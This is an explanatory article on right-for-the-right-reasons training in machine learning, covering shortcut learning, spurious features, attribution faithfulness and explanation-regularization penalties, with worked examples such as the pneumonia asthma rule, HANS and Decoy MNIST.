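# Right-for-the-right-reasons training and out-of-distribution robustness

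## What it means to be right for the right reasons

Right-for-the-right-reasons training is a family of machine-learning methods that give a model information about why an answer is correct, in addition to the answer itself. Models ordinarily learn from examples paired with correct answers, without any indication of which properties of an example make its answer correct. A model can therefore score well by relying on cues that merely accompany the right answer, then fail on data where they no longer do. Some methods mark the relevant words or image regions. Others supply edited examples, written reasoning steps or general principles. Researchers hope that a model with better reasons will perform better on unfamiliar data.

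*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a large American project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a less accurate program learned rules that people could read. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data, according to the American Association for the Advancement of Science abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic pneumonia patients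 straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatics home, withdrawing the care that made the rule true. Ordinary testing could not expose this danger because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. The team set the neural networks aside and used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each patient attribute a visible weight. Logistic regression had learned the same rule, but anyone could see the weight for asthma and change it. The team could have fixed the asthma rule in the neural networks too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody could find.

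Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer type of readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also lowered the predicted risk of patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause.

### The vocabulary

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is later used on. Data from the same source as the training data is in-distribution, and data from a different source is out-of-distribution (OOD). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example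 from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

Signs of disease in the lungs are core features in that task because they bear on whether the patient is ill. The metal token is a spurious feature because it correlates with the answer in the training data but has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. Which features are core and which are spurious depends on the intended task. A survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), includes this in its formal definition, which identifies the subset of input features relevant to solving the task in the intended way and treats any correlation between the answer and a feature outside that subset as spurious. The survey's running example is a model that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. The water behind the bird is spurious if the model is supposed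 to judge by the bird's body, but it is core if the model is supposed to judge by habitat, in which case the bird's appearance is spurious.

A shortcut is a decision rule that uses spurious features and works only while they keep predicting the answer. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately produced one by training a small network to tell stars from moons in images where every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was in one of the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance when the layout changed, because it had learned location and ignored shape. Location, shape and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes in the original images, so testing on more images of that kind could not have shown which of the three the network was using.

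Asthma fits this scheme less neatly than the metal token does. It affects a pneumonia patient's risk, so any doctor would consider it a core feature, but the model had the direction of the effect wrong. Caruana and colleagues mention two repairs: deleting the asthma term, or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Only the second puts the medical knowledge into the model. Many later methods can specify which parts of the input a model should use, which constrains it less than specifying how those parts should affect its prediction.

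An attribution gives each part of an input a score meant to show how much the model's output depended on that part. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) computed these scores for a classifier that sorted posts from an atheist and a Christian internet discussion group. As expected, "church" and "service" counted towards Christianity. But the number 13 also counted towards Christianity, and "edu" counted towards atheism.

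The human counterpart is a rationale, the words or image regions that a person marks as justifying the answer. In a negative film review, these might be the phrases that state the verdict. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven text datasets with rationales. Each rationale should be enough to support the answer, but annotators did not necessarily mark all the evidence, so an unmarked word may still be relevant. Annotators also did not fully agree with each other. In the six datasets with reported agreement, Cohen's kappa ranged from about 0.62 to 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

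Plausibility is how well a model's attribution matches the human rationale. For example, an attribution is plausible if its highest scores fall on the phrases a reader would have underlined. Faithfulness is how well an attribution, or a model's stated reason, reflects what determined the output. An attribution can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the system reached its answers.

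Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness. A person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation, and a person who does not know can only judge whether it sounds convincing. Researchers therefore test the model instead, often by deleting the words that an explanation singles out. DeYoung and colleagues define the comprehensiveness of a rationale *r* for an input *x* as

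comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

where m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted answer *j*, and x∖r is the input without the rationale. Suppose a model is 95% sure that a review is negative, and 40% sure once the highlighted phrases are gone. The score is 0.55, and the phrases evidently mattered. If its confidence only drops to 93%, then either the phrases had little influence or the rest of the review carried the same message. A companion measure, sufficiency, compares the model's confidence on the full text with its confidence on the highlighted phrases alone.

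### Reasons without understanding

A "reason" in this literature is a feature that the model's output depends on and that people accept as relevant to the answer. A model can have reasons in this sense without understanding anything. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with rats that used the smell of the paint to find their way through a maze. The rats had seemed to be using fine differences in wall colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that machine learning researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance.

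A model can also use the right part of an image but rely on the wrong feature within it. Standard image networks rely heavily on texture, and one of them labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. An attribution map for that network could highlight the animal, where a person would also look, even though the network was ignoring the shape that makes it a cat.

### A definition that assumes the result

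Ross and colleagues gave the field its name. Their paper cites the pneumonia model as a motivation, though it gives the predicted outcome as hospital readmission when it was death. They call a model right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned "generalize well and conform to domain experts' knowledge about the problem". Generalizing well is already a form of robustness. Under this definition, a model that follows expert knowledge but fails on new data was never right for the right reasons, so its failure cannot count as evidence against the method.

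Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write that some features are called spurious because their link to the answer tends to change when real-world data shifts. If that is what the word means, avoiding spurious features helps under distribution shift more or less by definition. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers for how researchers use the term, sometimes placing a paper in several categories. In 44% of the papers, a correlation was objectionable because it would not generalize, in 36% because it was irrelevant to the task, in 28% because it was harmful, and in 18% because a human would not use it. Only 4% relied on the standard statistical meaning, that the correlation is not causal.

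These criteria can conflict. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night, because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other. A model that predicted tides from moonlight would be using a spurious correlation in the statistical sense, but its predictions might be fairly accurate for a very long time.

Whether better reasons make models more robust is an open question only if the two are defined separately. A model has the right reasons if it depends on features that are appropriate by the standards of the task, and its robustness is its accuracy on OOD data. Under these definitions, a model can have the right reasons and still perform poorly on OOD data, or perform well there with the wrong ones.

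### The argument in three steps

The case for this kind of training runs as follows:

1. Training makes the model's explanations match human reasons.
2. A model whose explanations match human reasons relies on core features.
3. A model that relies on core features is more accurate on OOD data.

The easiest part to check is whether a model's explanations come to match human reasons. Researchers measure this match, called plausibility, on held-out examples before and after training. An improvement is not very surprising, because many of the methods directly reward agreement with the annotations, and it is little evidence for the rest of the argument. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, planted several kinds of shortcuts in a dataset and trained models with objectives that constrain attributions. On average, their measure of plausibility rose by up to 14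 percentage points and accuracy by at most 1.6.

Matching explanations show that a model relies on core features only if the explanations are faithful. Ross and colleagues state this condition explicitly, saying that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for some attribution methods, using the scores to decide whether a model's output changes with a given feature is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing without further knowledge of the model. The result applies to methods that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline) and linear (the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their scores). The gradient scores that Ross and colleagues used are not complete,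 so the theorem does not cover them directly, but a gradient describes only the model's response to very small changes in the input.

Changing the input and watching the answer gives better evidence. If a bird classifier keeps its answer when someone swaps the lake behind a duck for a forest, but changes it when someone replaces the duck, it depends on the duck, whatever its attribution map looks like. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) reports a different sort of check, using models that answer questions about images. Over 4 million predictions, answers with more plausible explanations were more often correct when the explanations also passed tests of faithfulness, but plausibility had essentially no relation to accuracy when the explanations did badly on those tests. Ying and colleagues note that this is a correlation.

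To test whether relying on core features raises OOD accuracy, one would compare models that differ in their measured reliance, using data where the spurious correlation no longer holds and controlling for in-distribution accuracy. Ying and colleagues tried something close to this on one set of artificial scenes. They scored models on whether they answered correctly from the important regions alone, whether their answers stayed the same when unimportant regions changed, and whether they became unsure when shown only unimportant regions. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with OOD accuracy. Adding the three scores to it gave 0.852, which was no improvement. The scores could be poor measures of what a model relies on, so the result may be evidence against them more than against the idea that relying on core features helps.

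Core features may not always be enough, because their relation to the answer can also change from one setting to another, as it does for asthma between patients in intensive care and patients at home. A separate body of experiments tests whether this relation is less likely to change for features that cause the outcome.

A rise in OOD accuracy does not by itself show that better reasons caused it, because the same training can help in other ways. Ross and colleagues note that penalizing a model's sensitivity to every input, including relevant ones, can improve generalization, though such a penalty contains no information about reasons. A method may also improve a model generally, raising OOD accuracy along with in-distribution accuracy. The most informative control is to replace the human annotations with random ones and train again. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work by Shrestha and colleagues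 in which the gains of several methods for image question answering survived that replacement, so the human annotators' reasons had not produced them. The gains from Ying and colleagues' own method disappeared under the same test, which is much better evidence that the annotations mattered.

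## How models come to rely on shortcuts

Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimize its average error, or loss, on the training examples. The loss depends only on the model's answers, so two models that give the same answers have the same loss, even if one uses core features and the other uses spurious ones.

Geirhos and colleagues describe the decision rules a model could learn as nested sets. Some rules give right answers on the training data. Some of those also work on new data from the same source, while the others fit only accidents of the training examples. A still smaller set keeps working when the data changes. Neither training nor ordinary testing can identify the rules in this smallest set.

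### Two perfect cues

Suppose a model receives two cues, one core and one spurious, each with the value +1 or −1. The correct answer *y* is also +1 or −1, and both cues always equal it in the training data. The model multiplies the core cue by a weight *a* and the spurious cue by a weight *b*, then outputs the sign of their sum. On every training example this sum is (a + b)·y, so the loss depends only on a + b. A model with a = 4 and b = 0 therefore has the same loss as one with a = 0 and b = 4. Their losses would still be equal with more data of the same kind, but the two models give opposite outputs whenever the cues disagree.

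The loss does not determine how the weight is divided between the cues, so the training procedure does. Suppose the spurious cue is more prominent in the input and takes the values +3 and −3. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes each weight in small steps, in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the loss. Starting from zero, the weight on the spurious cue grows three times as fast as the weight on the core cue. Because that weight multiplies a cue that is also three times as large, the spurious cue contributes nine times as much to the total, and the model follows it whenever the two cues conflict. Both cues predicted the answer perfectly in training, but the spurious one was easier to learn, a property researchers call availability.

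Large networks also have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules rather than complicated ones that fit equally well. Geirhos and colleagues trace it partly to the usual training procedure, which favours simple functions, especially when it takes large steps. Cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, adds to the effect. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer, so once a simple rule makes the model confident and correct, the loss is close to zero and little error remains to make the model learn anything else. In extreme cases, networks have relied on a single pixel and ignored the rest of the image. Similarly, animals that have learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn a second signal that predicts it just as well.

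Whether a feature is simple depends on the network. The small network that told stars from moons by their location had a separate connection to every pixel, which made location easy to use. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken that shortcut. Networks can also use fine patterns that are almost invisible to people, who therefore cannot list the likely shortcuts just by looking at the data.

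A larger dataset does not necessarily help, because many spurious correlations have natural causes. Cows usually stand on grass, so most photographs of cows show grass, however large the dataset. Image networks have failed to recognise cows on beaches and labelled empty green hills as grazing sheep. Deleting a spurious feature may not work either, if other features carry the same information. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names would not have fixed it, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college.

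### When the spurious cue is more accurate

Often the spurious cue predicts the training answers better than the core cue does, and then the loss favours it outright. Suppose that the core cue *c* is right 80% of the time and the spurious cue *s* is right 95% of the time. Both answers are equally common, and the cues are independent given the label, meaning that for a given correct answer, whether one cue is right has no bearing on whether the other is. Bayes' rule then gives the best possible prediction from the two cues:

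ln [P(y = +1) / P(y = −1)] = c · ln(0.80/0.20) + s · ln(0.95/0.05) = 1.39c + 2.94s

The left side is the log-odds of the answer +1, and the weights are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and ln 19 ≈ 2.94. The spurious cue has the larger weight, so it determines the sign of the total, and the model follows it whenever the two cues conflict.

| Core cue | Spurious cue | Share of training data | Share after the shift | Model's answer |
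|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | 4% | right |
| right | wrong | 4% | 76% | wrong |
| wrong | right | 19% | 1% | right |
| wrong | wrong | 1% | 19% | wrong |

A model that follows only the spurious cue is right 95% of the time on the training data, while a model that uses only the core cue is right 80% of the time. If the spurious cue reverses, so that it is right only 5% of the time, the first model's accuracy falls to 5% and the second's stays at 80%. The two models would be equally accurate if the spurious cue were right 80% of the time.

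The model's confidence is misleading too. When the cues agree, it gives its answer a probability of 98.7%, which is accurate in training. After the reversal, 83% of the answers it gives with that confidence are wrong.

The training worked correctly here, because following the spurious cue is the best policy for data like the training data. Teaching the model to do otherwise requires information that the examples do not contain. Making the model ignore the cue also lowers in-distribution accuracy, by 15 percentage points in this example.

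The model makes some use of the core cue. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the best model that uses only the spurious cue and 0.50 for the best that uses only the core cue. An attribution method could correctly show that the core cue influenced the output, because the cue changes the model's confidence, although it never changes the answer.

### Language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference*, suspected that models were answering by comparing words. A model might accept any hypothesis made from the premise's words, and so wrongly infer from "The doctors visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctors. Two narrower versions of this rule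 accept a hypothesis if it is an unbroken run of words from the premise, or a complete grammatical unit within it. A model using the first would wrongly infer from "The senator near the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced. A model using the second would wrongly infer from "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" that the actor slept.

These rules work well on MNLI, a standard training set of 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right about 89% of the time when it applies. The narrower rules are right about 95% of the time. Following the overlap rule whenever it applies makes a model mislabel fewer than one in a thousand training examples. Of the 261 contradicting pairs, 133 may not count against the rule, because they have a negation in the premise only, and a model could handle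 them with a second shortcut that treats such negations as contradictions.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to find out what models had learned. They wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 examples from each. The rules give the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong answer in the rest. The team then tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time.

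BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored between 95% and 99% on examples where the premise implied the hypothesis. Where the premise did not, BERT scored 16% on the word-overlap examples, 4% on the run-of-words examples and 16% on the grammatical-unit examples, although guessing would have given 50%. It got every example wrong where the subject and object had swapped places. The other three models mostly did worse.

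Linguists who did not know the test answered 97% of the examples correctly, and crowdworkers 76%, so the sentences were not too confusing for people to judge. The crowdworkers did about equally well on both kinds of example, which suggests that they were not using the overlap rules.

BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, but it failed because training on MNLI had done little to make it use that ability for inference. McCoy and colleagues cite separate tests in which the same version of BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's scores on all six parts of HANS rounded to 100%, and its MNLI score hardly changed.

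The added examples came from the same templates as the test, so BERT could have memorized the templates. To check, the team left some sentence types out of the training data and tested the models on those. BERT's score on sentences with swapped subjects and objects still rose from 0% to 100%. But when the team left out passive sentences that do imply the hypothesis, BERT's score on them fell from 100% to 0%. The training data still contained passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, which was to reject every passive.

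### Texture and shape

The best-known evidence in image recognition comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Both chose among 16 categories, and the instructions to people did not mention shape or texture.

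When their answers matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so 22.1% of the time, and the other three networks in the main comparison ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Texture alone may be nearly enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects. Its top five predictions still included the right category for 70.0% of the photographs. The team then repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the overall shapes but made the textures useless for telling categories apart. When the same kind of network was trained and tested on these images, its top-five accuracy was only 10.0%.

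A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the ordinary network under almost every distortion tested, including noise and changes in contrast, though not blurring. Its greater reliance on shape may explain this robustness, but the repainted images also differed from photographs in other ways, and training on such varied images could itself make a network less sensitive to distortion. The experiment changed the training images and the network's reliance on shape together, so it cannot separate these explanations. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after normal training. A network trained on both kinds of image and then tuned on photographs reached 76.7%.

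In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the claim about texture. They object to tests that force a choice between conflicting cues, so they suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured how much people and networks relied on each. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods can substantially reduce this reliance. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

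The two-cue example shows how both sets of results could hold. A model with weights of 1.39 and 2.94 follows the second cue in every conflict, so a forced choice would suggest that it ignores the first. Yet the first cue has nearly a third of the total weight, and removing it would weaken the model's predictions. Conflict tests show which cue the model follows when the two disagree, while suppression tests show how much its predictions worsen without each one. The results on conflicting images can therefore be correct without establishing that the networks had learned little about shape. Small pieces of contour may also count as local shape in one experiment and as part of a texture in the other.

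Texture is also less clearly spurious than a hospital's metal token, since elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant. The complaint is that the networks gave texture too much weight relative to the animal's outline.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Researchers can assemble a dataset in a way that makes a spurious cue predict the label almost perfectly. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other people from another. A network could therefore predict the diagnosis from any feature that distinguished the two collections.

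In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied neural networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks looked highly accurate on new images from the collections they were trained on but did much worse on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps and artificially altered images suggested that the networks relied on features outside the lungs, such as markers labeling the left or right side of the body.

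The source of an image could predict the correct label almost perfectly, which the hospital in the earlier pneumonia data could not. Learning the signs of disease in the lungs would therefore have done little to improve a network's accuracy during training.

### Current models

The networks in these experiments were small by today's standards, and their developers trained or tuned them for one task. Current models learn from far broader data, in which any single spurious correlation is less likely to dominate. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that answer questions about images still depend on such correlations. They began with 11,225 questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and looked for errors that a misleading feature could explain. An umbrella, for example, might lead a model to report rain in a sunny scene. They then generated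 images with and without the suspected feature, leaving the question and the right answer unchanged. They kept a case only if at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the feature present.

This left 124 cases, about 1% of the original errors. The best of 15 models scored 51% on generated images that contained the misleading feature, compared with 41% for guessing. The same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Because Yang and colleagues selected cases that were difficult for models, the low scores do not show how often such errors occur. The paired images are better evidence that the misleading features caused at least some of the errors.

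Asking the models to reason step by step helped only somewhat, and it can introduce shortcuts of its own. Explicitly warning them about spurious features helped more, raising GPT-4o's score on the generated images from 43% to 58%. Further training on misleading images raised one small open model's score from 35% to 78% on the original questions, which involved correlations absent from that training. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. Yang and colleagues infer that the model had been using shortcuts to do well on those questions, much as the two-cue model does. These scores are from early 2025, and all of the models are now old.

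Rewording test questions is another way to look for superficial rules. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that changing the surface form of questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. The paper attributes much of this drop to models having seen the questions before, and finds signs of that for 13.8% of the questions. A drop in accuracy after rewording cannot by itself show whether a model memorized individual questions or learned a shortcut, which is a rule that applies to many questions.

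The newest evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which presents a Google benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family starts from one question, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The other three change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues wrote new starting questions, so models are less likely to have memorized the answers. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, in May and June 2026.

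By November, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Human raters averaged 90.8% on the starting questions. But when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly, four times each, the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on whole families.

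A drop of this kind can happen without shortcuts. If Astra had an independent 2.2% chance of getting each answer wrong, it would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. Its actual score was much higher, so its errors must have clustered in a small number of families. Shortcuts could produce such clusters, since a faulty rule would fail repeatedly on the same variant, but so could pictures that are hard for the model to make out. Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, and Faisal reports that many of these were errors in counting or in judging positions and directions.

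The top five models also scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so most of their failures were lapses on tasks they could do. A model that always applied the same faulty rule would tend to fail on every try. The exam is therefore good evidence that current models are inconsistent on easy questions, but weak evidence that they rely on shortcuts. Showing that a model relies on a shortcut would require variants that reverse a particular suspected cue, as HANS did with word overlap, and errors that follow that cue.

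## Penalizing a model for using irrelevant inputs

If two cues both predict every training answer, the ordinary loss does not favor the core one. Explanation regularization adds a term to the loss so that it does. In its best-known form, a person marks the parts of each input that should not matter, and the added term grows with the model's sensitivity to those parts. Ross and colleagues introduced this version in 2017, and many later methods modify it.

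### The loss

Ross and colleagues train a network to minimize

L = − Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where n counts the training examples, k the possible answers and j the parts of the input, such as pixels.

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, in which yₙₖ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives answer k. The last term is weight decay, a common penalty on large weights θ that applies whether or not the model relies on relevant inputs.

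In the middle term, the human annotation Aₙⱼ is 1 if the annotator considers part j of example n irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative, known as the input gradient, measures how fast the log-probabilities change when that part of the input changes slightly. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count equally, and multiplying by Aₙⱼ drops every part the annotator did not mark from the penalty. The constant λ₁ sets the strength of the penalty.

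Each example has its own marks, so the same corner can be irrelevant in one picture and relevant in another. An example without marks adds nothing to the penalty, so annotators can skip much of the dataset. The marked inputs stay in the data, and the model can still use one if doing so lowers the cross-entropy enough to outweigh the penalty. Ross and colleagues preferred penalizing the marked inputs to deleting them because people's marks may be imprecise.

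### A model with two inputs

The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression with two inputs, where ŷ, the probability of the positive answer, depends on the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the annotator marks input 2 in every example. The derivative of log ŷ with respect to x₂ is w₂(1 − ŷ). The derivative of log(1 − ŷ), for the negative answer, is −w₂ŷ. They add up to w₂(1 − 2ŷ), so the penalty for one example is

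λ₁ · w₂² · (1 − 2ŷ)²

The penalty distinguishes between two models with equal cross-entropy in the earlier example, where both cues are perfect. A model with a weight of 4 on the core cue and 0 on the spurious cue gives every right answer a probability of 98.2%, as does a model with these weights swapped. Once the annotator has marked the spurious cue, the penalty is zero for the first model and about 14.9λ₁ per example for the second.

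For confident predictions, (1 − 2ŷ)² is close to 1 and the penalty is close to λ₁w₂², so it acts as weight decay on w₂ alone. At the decision boundary, where ŷ = 0.5, the penalty vanishes however large w₂ is, even though the probability is most sensitive to input 2 there. This does little harm in logistic regression, because every example shares the same w₂ and the confident ones push it towards zero. A deep network has no single weight for each input, and its output can be insensitive to tiny changes in an irrelevant input around every training example while still responding to larger ones.

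Ross and colleagues also considered requiring large gradients at relevant inputs, but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be, and in a good model they are often small. In the example, the derivative of ŷ with respect to the core cue is w₁ŷ(1 − ŷ). For the model with w₁ = 4, this is 1 at the decision boundary but only 0.07 on the training examples, where the model is confident for the right reason. Requiring large gradients would penalize that confidence.

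*Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) raises a related problem in medical imaging. The box a doctor draws around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, so a model that had to spread its evidence over the whole box would learn to use that tissue too.

The original penalty therefore only discourages the use of marked features, and the cross-entropy term determines which features replace them. If the data contain a second spurious feature that nobody marked, the model can switch to it. The penalty also cannot correct the direction of an effect, which the asthma rule required. Ross and colleagues suggest specifying directions as a future extension.

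### Tests with planted cues

The best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a modified version of a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues added a grey 4-by-4-pixel patch to a random corner of each image. The shade of the patch encoded the digit in the training images, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9, but was random in the test images.

Their small network scored 96% on test images of ordinary digits. With the patches, it scored 99.6% on the training images but only 55% on the test images. When they marked the patches as irrelevant and retrained the network, its test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary digits. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reports a similar recovery with a different network, from 78.9% to 98.8%, the same score that network reached without patches.

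The second test, Iris-Cancer, joined the records of 100 breast tumours to measurements of 100 iris flowers, so that each diagnosis always came with the same species of iris. A network trained on the combined records averaged 92% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 81% when Ross and colleagues removed the four flower measurements from the test data. A network trained with those measurements marked as irrelevant did almost equally well with and without them.

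Toy Color is a dataset of 5 by 5 pixel images in which two rules give the same answers. In one class, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. The network learned the corner rule every time. Marking the corners as irrelevant made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 annotated examples, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty were enough when every training batch included annotated examples. With weaker penalties or fewer annotations, the network often used a mixture of both rules.

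Marks could also reduce the amount of data needed. Penalizing every pixel except the corners brought the network to 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. But penalizing the corners lowered accuracy when there were few examples. Ross and colleagues suggest that the other rule may be harder to learn, because three pixels can differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4.

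In all three tests, the experimenters had planted the competing cue and knew where it was. Their marks covered it completely, and in Decoy MNIST it never overlapped the digit. The tests are good evidence that the penalty can stop a small network from using a known cue in a known place, but they don't show whether annotators would find an unknown cue or whether imperfect marks would work as well. The team also used real posts from the atheist and Christian discussion groups, but did not test human marks on them.

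### Setting the penalty and finding other rules

Developers usually set a constant such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on validation data held out from training. That fails if the validation data contain the same spurious cue. In the earlier example with an 80% core cue and a 95% spurious cue, a model that ignores the spurious cue loses 15 percentage points of validation accuracy, so developers using this procedure would choose no penalty.

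Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about the same size, which meant a value of 1,000 in most of their experiments. Setting λ₁ ten times too high or too low made little difference to accuracy, but much larger values made the cross-entropy negligible and left the network guessing. The rule needs no OOD data, but the team needed test data without the cue to check that it worked.

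They also propose a procedure called find-another-explanation for cases where nobody can say which inputs are irrelevant. It starts with an ordinary model and computes that model's input gradients on the training data. It then trains a new model with a penalty on the inputs that had the largest gradients, typically those with gradients at least 67% as large as the biggest. Each further round adds the newest model's most influential inputs to the penalized set. The procedure ends when accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then chooses among the models.

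On Toy Color, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third could use neither and did no better than guessing. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, though some later models went back to using the patches. On Iris-Cancer, later models did worse in training but better on the test data.

This procedure does not inherently favour core features. It helped on Decoy MNIST because the first model relied on the patches. If the first model had relied on the digits, the penalty would have pushed the second one towards the patches. Human judgement therefore enters only through the expert's choice at the end, and validation accuracy cannot replace that judgement if the validation data contain the same cue.

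### Cues that share the same pixels

Dembinsky and colleagues write the general form of these methods as the ordinary loss plus a second loss, weighted by λ, that compares the model's explanation with a target. Later variants change the explanation, the target or both.

Marking positions cannot separate two features that occupy the same pixels, such as the colour and shape of a digit. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, addressed this with contextual decomposition, an explanation method that splits a network's output into two parts:

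g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

Here β is the contribution of a chosen group of inputs, including interactions within the group, and γ is everything else. The penalty is the distance between β and a target value, usually zero. Rieger and colleagues say this also avoids the memory problem of gradient penalties, the simplest of which more than double the memory that training requires.

Rieger and colleagues tested their method on digits that each had their own colour in training, with the colours inverted in the test images. An isolated pixel reveals colour but not shape, so they penalized the contributions of single pixels but not those of groups of pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which still left most digits misclassified. With the input-gradient penalty it stayed at 0.2%, although the same penalty scored 99.0% on Decoy MNIST. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images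 to grey would have solved the task. They supplied one general rule and did not annotate individual images.

They also tested the penalty on an irrelevant cue that occurred naturally in the data. In a large collection of skin photographs, about half of the benign lesions had colourful patches next to them, while none of the cancers did. The team used a program to find regions whose colour differed from typical white skin, then penalized the patches' contribution to the model's predictions. On test images without patches, the F1 score, which combines the share of cancers a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose from 0.56 to 0.61. Leaving the images with patches out of the training data instead gave 0.59.

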